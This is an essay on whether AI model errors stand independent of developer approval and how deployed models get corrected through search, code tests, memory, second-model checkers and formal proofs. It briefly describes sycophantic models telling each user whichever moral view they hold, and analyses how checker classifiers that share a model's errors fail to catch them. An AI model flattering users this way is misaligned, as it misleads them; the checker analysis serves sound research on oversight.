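**A factual claim.** Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy to Jake Moffatt, and its answer would still have been false if its developers had read and approved it. The airline could have made the same answer true from then on by changing the policy, but the developers' approval alone wouldn't have changed it. Developers may also be mistaken about the policy, and could then sincerely approve the false answer and train the model to repeat it.

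Suppose developers tell their model never to begin an answer with "Certainly", and it does so anyway. The answer breaks the rule. If the developers decide they don't mind, they have made an exception to their own rule, and there is no other standard by which the opening could be wrong. Allowing the word is different from failing to notice it. A program that checks answers by searching only for lower-case letters might miss "CERTAINLY", but the answer would still break the rule.

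Some formatting rules don't depend on the developers' judgments. If a user asks for a file that her accounting software can open, the software may reject it over a missing bracket, whatever the developers think. If she asks for fewer than fifty words, whether the answer meets that limit is a matter of fact. The developers could decide to ignore her request, but that wouldn't change the word count.

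**Common sense.** *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measures common sense by agreement instead of assuming correct answers exist. In the study, 2,046 people rated 4,407 statements, with about 23 ratings per statement. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 models the same two questions. A model's score combines how often it agreed with the majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's view.

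One of the statements was "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost credit for its own answer and gained credit for its prediction. Its developers' approval would not have changed either result, because the ratings came from other people.

The answer to the first question still depends on approval, but of a different kind. If two of the 12 had changed their minds, Claude would have been in the majority without changing its answer. As Nguyen and colleagues put it, what counts as true on this measure depends entirely on what people say is true. An answer can therefore be wrong even if its developers approve of it, but not if the whole community does. This kind of error isn't objective, because an objective error would remain an error even if everyone approved.

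The second question has a more objective answer because it is about people's opinions. If Claude had predicted that most of the 21 people disagreed, it would have been wrong about them, even if they had all later praised its prediction. The measure also treats aphorisms and statements about the world the same way. If most people were wrong about Australia's capital, a model that named the right city would score lower on common sense.

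Ordinary benchmarks of common sense store a single answer to each question, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues cite an audit in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the stored answers. Some of those answers were presumably mistakes, but others may have been one person's opinion on a question that has no correct answer.

**A disputed value judgment.** If a model tells a user that eating meat is wrong, the developers' approval doesn't make the claim true on any common view of ethics. Someone who believes in moral facts would say that the developers could be mistaken about them. Someone who thinks that morality depends on a society's values would judge the claim by the values of the whole society, and the developers are only a small part of it. If moral statements only express attitudes and are never true or false, the model's answer can't be false, whether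 or not the developers approve of it. Choosing between these views would require a separate argument.

People can still find factual mistakes in the reasons a model gives. If it supports its answer with a figure for emissions from cattle, that figure can be wrong whatever the status of the moral conclusion.

Sycophancy complicates the moral case. Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias they describe favours whichever side the user has taken, rather than one fixed side of a debate. A model with this bias might tell one user that eating meat is wrong and the next that it is acceptable. Both users might be pleased, and raters might approve of each answer separately. If there is a single moral fact about eating meat, at least one of the answers is false, though perhaps nobody could prove which. A relativist could accept both if the two users really had different values and each answer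 was about the recipient's own values. Someone who denies that there are any moral truths could still object that the model had endorsed both sides, but its developers would be free to accept that inconsistency.

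## Can the facts correct a model after it is deployed?

Facts keep changing after a model's training ends. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026, a post Alex Chriss held before him. A model whose training text stops in mid-February can't have learned this.

A model connected to the web can still give an outdated answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched PayPal's site, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article from the site.

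### What a correction requires

Without search, Luna would have at most what Reynolds calls derivative answerability, which a model inherits from corrections people made before its training. It depends on what the training text preserved, so a model trained on propaganda may inherit corrections people made to please a party rather than to match the facts. Search adds live answerability, because a change at PayPal can reach Luna's answer through a web page.

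Reynolds's preprint of August 2026 argues that even a live route may not be enough. An arrangement has corrective control only if it can detect a new discrepancy and repair it. He lists five features that this requires, which apply to the PayPal case as follows:

1. **Target access.** News of the change has to reach the arrangement. A current page about PayPal's leadership could have supplied it, but the model opened no page.
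2. **Detectability.** The arrangement has to register that its answer conflicts with some standard it can consult, such as a dated announcement.
3. **Independence of the check.** The check must not simply repeat the error. A second model trained on the same old text would probably answer "Chriss" too.
4. **Attribution.** The conflict has to be specific enough to guide a repair. A warning that something on the page is out of date wouldn't show whether to change the name, the job or the company.
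5. **Effective uptake.** The answer has to change for the better, and in time to matter. A model that receives the announcement and still answers "Chriss" fails here.

All five features have to lie on one connected path. Recording the announcement doesn't help if the only reviewer who can change the answer never sees the record. Above that minimum, each feature can be stronger or weaker. Reynolds doesn't combine them into a single score, because one arrangement may have a more independent check while another gives more specific warnings. The features also describe how well an arrangement can correct errors, not how often it does, so one that is rarely wrong may still have excellent corrective control.

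Reynolds predicts that each new route will help mainly with the tasks that need it. He proposes testing this with two sets of medical questions, one that published guidelines can answer and one that requires a current measurement of a patient. Access to records should help mostly with the first set, and a measuring tool with the second. If access to records helped equally with both, that would be evidence against his distinction between the routes.

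These predictions are untested. Reynolds ran simulations, but they test only the method he proposes for comparing his account with simpler ones, and provide no evidence about language models. In one simulated world, he made uptake affect the results and left it out of the rival analysis, so his own analysis was bound to have an advantage. Other simulations test whether the method would detect that a simpler account was good enough. Reynolds also concedes that a rival could explain any result by the amount of information an arrangement can use, if "use" includes checking and revision. His five features are justified only if they predict new cases better than a rival account whose terms researchers fixed in advance.

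Still, they help to sort the evidence that other researchers have collected. The routes that people add to a deployed model differ in what they can carry and in how long a correction lasts:

| Route | What new fact can reach the output? | How long does a correction last? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What a page or record now contains | For that answer, or until the conversation ends |
| Code execution | What a program does when it runs | In the repaired file, until someone changes it |
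| Repeated sampling | None from outside the model | For that answer |
| Images | How something looked in the picture | While the picture remains in the conversation |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer knows or looks up | For that answer, unless someone records the correction |
| Stored memory | What a user said in an earlier conversation | Until the system overwrites or loses it |

None of these routes changes the model's weights. If a user corrects a chatbot that keeps no memory, it may give the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old answer.

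### Finding the page and using it

Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, on topics such as sports transfers, company finances and drug labels. Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of their open-ended questions correctly. With its ordinary web search, it got 93.5% right, not counting questions it declined. Search can therefore bring new facts into a model's answers.

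However, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, relying instead on the short extracts in the search results. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed, but a further test suggests that reading the page matters. The model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

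For a smaller model, qwen3-8b, the same change only reduced accepted claims from 16 to 8 out of 49. Walters and colleagues examined this model's layers using prompts that asserted a footballer's old club. Some prompts also contained his current Wikipedia page. One prompt gave Anthony Gordon's club as Newcastle United, while the page gave it as Barcelona. When the model failed, the new club typically ranked above the old one at first in the upper layers, but fell below it in the last few. These readings don't show what caused the reversal, but they suggest that the new fact got quite far through the model before it was lost, and so that the model had access to the fact but failed to use it.

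Retrieval can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine on deference to federal agencies. They gave models an outdated document and counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly without it. Even with no instruction to trust the document, Llama abandoned 30% of its right answers and Qwen 37%. Models followed matching up-to-date documents 97 to 100% of the time, so they were able to use documents well but were poor at judging whether one still applied.

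In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the same document and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the document's advice was in force on one date and superseded on the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A large model could therefore apply an expiry date it was given, but real documents seldom include one.

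Questions that require several steps are harder. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on such questions from 48.6% to 70.1%. To find out why the best systems still failed, they reran the model with only the documents that supported the right answer. If it succeeded, they added the other search results back. If it then failed again, they attributed the failure to distraction by those results, which was the main problem they found.

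Choosing the newest document wouldn't prevent this. A 2026 page may correctly state that Taylor Swift has the most Album of the Year wins among artists, but that doesn't answer a question that isn't limited to artists. Hu and colleagues also found that 76% of the errors in their reference answers were answers that had gone out of date.

### Running the code or asking again

Running a program can expose an error that no web page mentions. The fix stays in the file, and a saved test may catch the same bug months later, even though the model has learned nothing. But running a program doesn't check whether its data is current. A program that looks up PayPal's chief executive in an old table can run without errors and print "Alex Chriss" even if someone else now has the job.

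The value of a test also depends on where it came from. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, found that GPT-4o's programs were more likely to be correct if they passed tests GPT-4o had written. But a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when writing the test.

The same difficulty arises when developers have a model answer several times and take the most common answer. In one of Dai and colleagues' problems, a program has to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time and made one mistake 23% of the time, so a vote over many samples would favour the mistake. Similarly, a model asked about PayPal a hundred times without search would presumably answer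 "Chriss" again and again.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can still reveal an error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one person's birthday three times and got three different dates, so at least two had to be false. The disagreement doesn't show which date is right, if any.

Reynolds predicts that images will help more with recognising things than with measuring them. The experiment in which models estimated the size of objects in photographs gives this prediction limited support, because the photographs improved most scores only modestly. An image also doesn't show what happened after it was taken.

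He predicts that human review will help most where reviewers know the subject and respond quickly. There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how well such review corrects deployed models, but two smaller observations suggest caution. The three evaluators who read Gemini's claims about a non-existent UNESCO charter in 2025 raised no objection. Ahmed and colleagues gave 200 answers more review than most chatbot answers get. Two doctoral students classified them as current, superseded or unclear, but disagreed about 48, which a third person had to settle.

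### Rachel's move and the broken leg

Stored memory can carry a correction from one conversation to the next. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested how well models keep facts up to date, using 78 questions about things that had changed during earlier conversations. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could read the full conversations, and 77% when it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each conversation. In one case, someone named Rachel had moved to the suburbs, but the model answered that it had no information about her.

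Three hundred characters is very little space for notes, so Patel also tried a higher limit. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the number of conversations rose from about two to 48, and it stayed at 28% when the notes could be 24 times as long. This suggests that lack of space wasn't the whole problem, though the comparison used only 25 questions. Patel, who works for a company called Vrin, also trained a small model to keep the latest value of a fact. Its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78 in a single training run.

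An update is harder to notice when nobody states it directly. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The two messages don't contradict each other, but an assistant that then recommends a cycling route has missed that the user probably can't cycle for now.

Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and posed three questions about each: one directly about whether the old fact still held, one that assumed it did, and one seeking advice that depended on the new fact. The best model they tested got 55.2% right overall. The new fact was available in the record of the conversations, but the models often failed to detect that it made an older memory obsolete.

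Lasting memory can also preserve errors. If a system stores "Alex Chriss runs PayPal" after a bad search, it can repeat the error in later conversations, even when the user asks something else about the company.

### Two checkers with the same accuracy

Developers often add a second model to check the first. How much this helps depends on which errors the two share. Suppose a model judges 1,000 true-or-false claims and gets 200 wrong. Two checkers judge the same claims, and each also gets 200 wrong. One checker repeats 140 of the original model's errors, while the other repeats only 40. We would expect 40 if a checker's errors were unrelated to the original model's, because each checker gets a fifth of all claims wrong.

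A checker flags a claim whenever its answer differs from the original one. The first checker catches 60 errors, because it repeats the other 140. It also makes 60 mistakes elsewhere, and these fall on claims that the original model had right. The second checker's figures follow in the same way:

| | Repeats 140 errors | Repeats 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 160 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 60 | 160 |
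| Total claims flagged | 120 | 320 |
| Errors left among unflagged claims | 140 of 880 (16%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

The more independent checker catches 100 more errors, but reviewers have to look at 200 more claims, half of which are correct. The extra work is worthwhile if the claims are about drug doses and a pharmacist can look each one up in a minute. It may not be if the claims are trivial, or if reviewers get so many false alarms that they begin to ignore every alarm.

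Something other than the checker also has to settle the disagreements. If the arrangement replaced every flagged answer with the checker's answer, the first checker would remove 60 errors and introduce 60, while the second would remove 160 and introduce 160. Either way, 200 of the 1,000 answers would still be wrong, because the final answers would all be the checker's own. Independence helps if a person or a record can decide between the two answers, or if the arrangement can withhold disputed answers.

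Reynolds proposes measuring how often a checker repeats the original model's errors and how often it objects to right answers. He thinks we can't judge a checker by its origin alone. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, sends each action it proposes to a separate classifier, which can block actions that look destructive. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files it was protecting, but Reynolds notes that nobody measured whether this made its errors less like the agent's.

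### Solving the problem backwards

A checker from another company may not help much either, since Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different models make similar mistakes. Their method instead changes the problem to get a second check from the same model.

If the original task is to convert a number of seconds into minutes and seconds, the reversed task is to convert minutes and seconds back into seconds. The model writes a program for each task, and the tool runs them to check whether the second undoes the first. Because the programs do different things, an error in one is unlikely to cancel out an error in the other. If several inputs give the same output, the reversed program has to list them all. For problems with more than one right answer, the tool also requires a program that lists every acceptable answer.

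Dai and colleagues tested this on 175 programming problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generating 30 programs at a time. Agreement between a program and a solution to the reversed problem was better evidence of correctness than any of the older checks. Across the three versions of the method, this agreement raised the chance that a program was correct by 14 to 17 percentage points more than agreement with a formal condition the model wrote. The estimates are fairly uncertain, and the widest 95% confidence interval ran from 3.7 to 22.7 points.

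The tool could also decline to choose a program. When it did choose, it was correct about 7 percentage points more often than a rule that accepted a program only if at least half the samples behaved the same way. On five problems, it found a correct GPT-4o program where that rule had declined to choose. Translating the problem into Chinese before asking again helped very little, presumably because the model still solved it in the same way.

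Dai and colleagues call the method semantic triangulation, but one model takes the place of both speakers in Davidson's triangle. If both programs assumed that a minute had 100 seconds, each would still undo the other. And if the user had described the wrong problem, both programs could be correct solutions to the problem described.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

Mathematicians can check a model's work more strictly. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter how the model found the proof or how convincing it sounds. A proven theorem also stays true, unlike a claim about who runs a company, which can go out of date.

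In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with formal proofs in Lean. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warned the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A false step in those results may survive until an expert finds it. In February, OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

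But a proof checker such as Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one someone meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model wrote "some even number" in place of "every even number", 4 = 2 + 2 would prove the statement. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but a manuscript that claimed to prove Goldbach's conjecture would still be wrong.

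Dai and colleagues found similar mistakes in formal conditions for programs. For the problem with the question marks, GPT-4o wrote the same condition 73% of the time, and that condition accepted both the right program and the common wrong one. In another task, a program had to select at least as many black balls as white ones. The model wrote a program that always selected equal numbers and a condition with the same mistake, so the program passed.

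Mathematical results could go wrong in this way too if one model writes both the manuscript and the formal statement. For the ten earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised the results. OpenAI gives this account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The account doesn't show that any of the formal statements is wrong. A mathematician can also check that a statement means what was intended much faster than she can check a long proof, if she also checks the definitions it relies on.

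### Who does the correcting?

Most of these corrections come from web pages, test programs, proof checkers and people. One might therefore object that the facts correct the people and tools around a model, and that the error was never the model's.

The blogger anotherpanacea argues in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a model's sentence can often refer to something, but the model can't reliably determine whether it has, and only a wider arrangement of people, tools and institutions can answer for the model's failures. The post's example is a lawyer named Lee, whose brief cited a nonexistent case, *Matter of Bourguignon*. Lee was answerable because she had a professional duty to find the case and read it, whereas a model isn't a member of the bar and can't be disbarred.

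This seems right about responsibility, and Reynolds wouldn't disagree, since he attributes corrective control to the arrangement and never to the model alone. He also limits what the arrangement includes. A law librarian who could have spotted the invented case is part of it only if her check can still affect what happens to the brief. Otherwise every chatbot would get credit for everything anyone could have looked up.

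A mistake can still be a model's own even if the model needs outside help to find it. A nurse who misreads a thermometer may find out only when a colleague takes the patient's temperature again, but the nurse still made the mistake. If a mistake counted as someone's own only when they could find it without help, people would make very few mistakes of their own.

It is often possible to tell whether the search or the model failed. If the search results contain no current page about a footballer, the search has failed. If his current page is in the prompt and qwen3-8b still gives his old club, the model has failed. Ahmed and colleagues used two prompts with the same document but different dates, and copied the model's internal state at the date from one prompt into the other. The model's preference between the old and current answers largely shifted to match the prompt the state came from.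 Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

So the model is one of the parts a correction has to pass through, and it can block the correction. To call the error the model's own in a fuller sense, we would still need a reason to think that one of its states represented the player's club.
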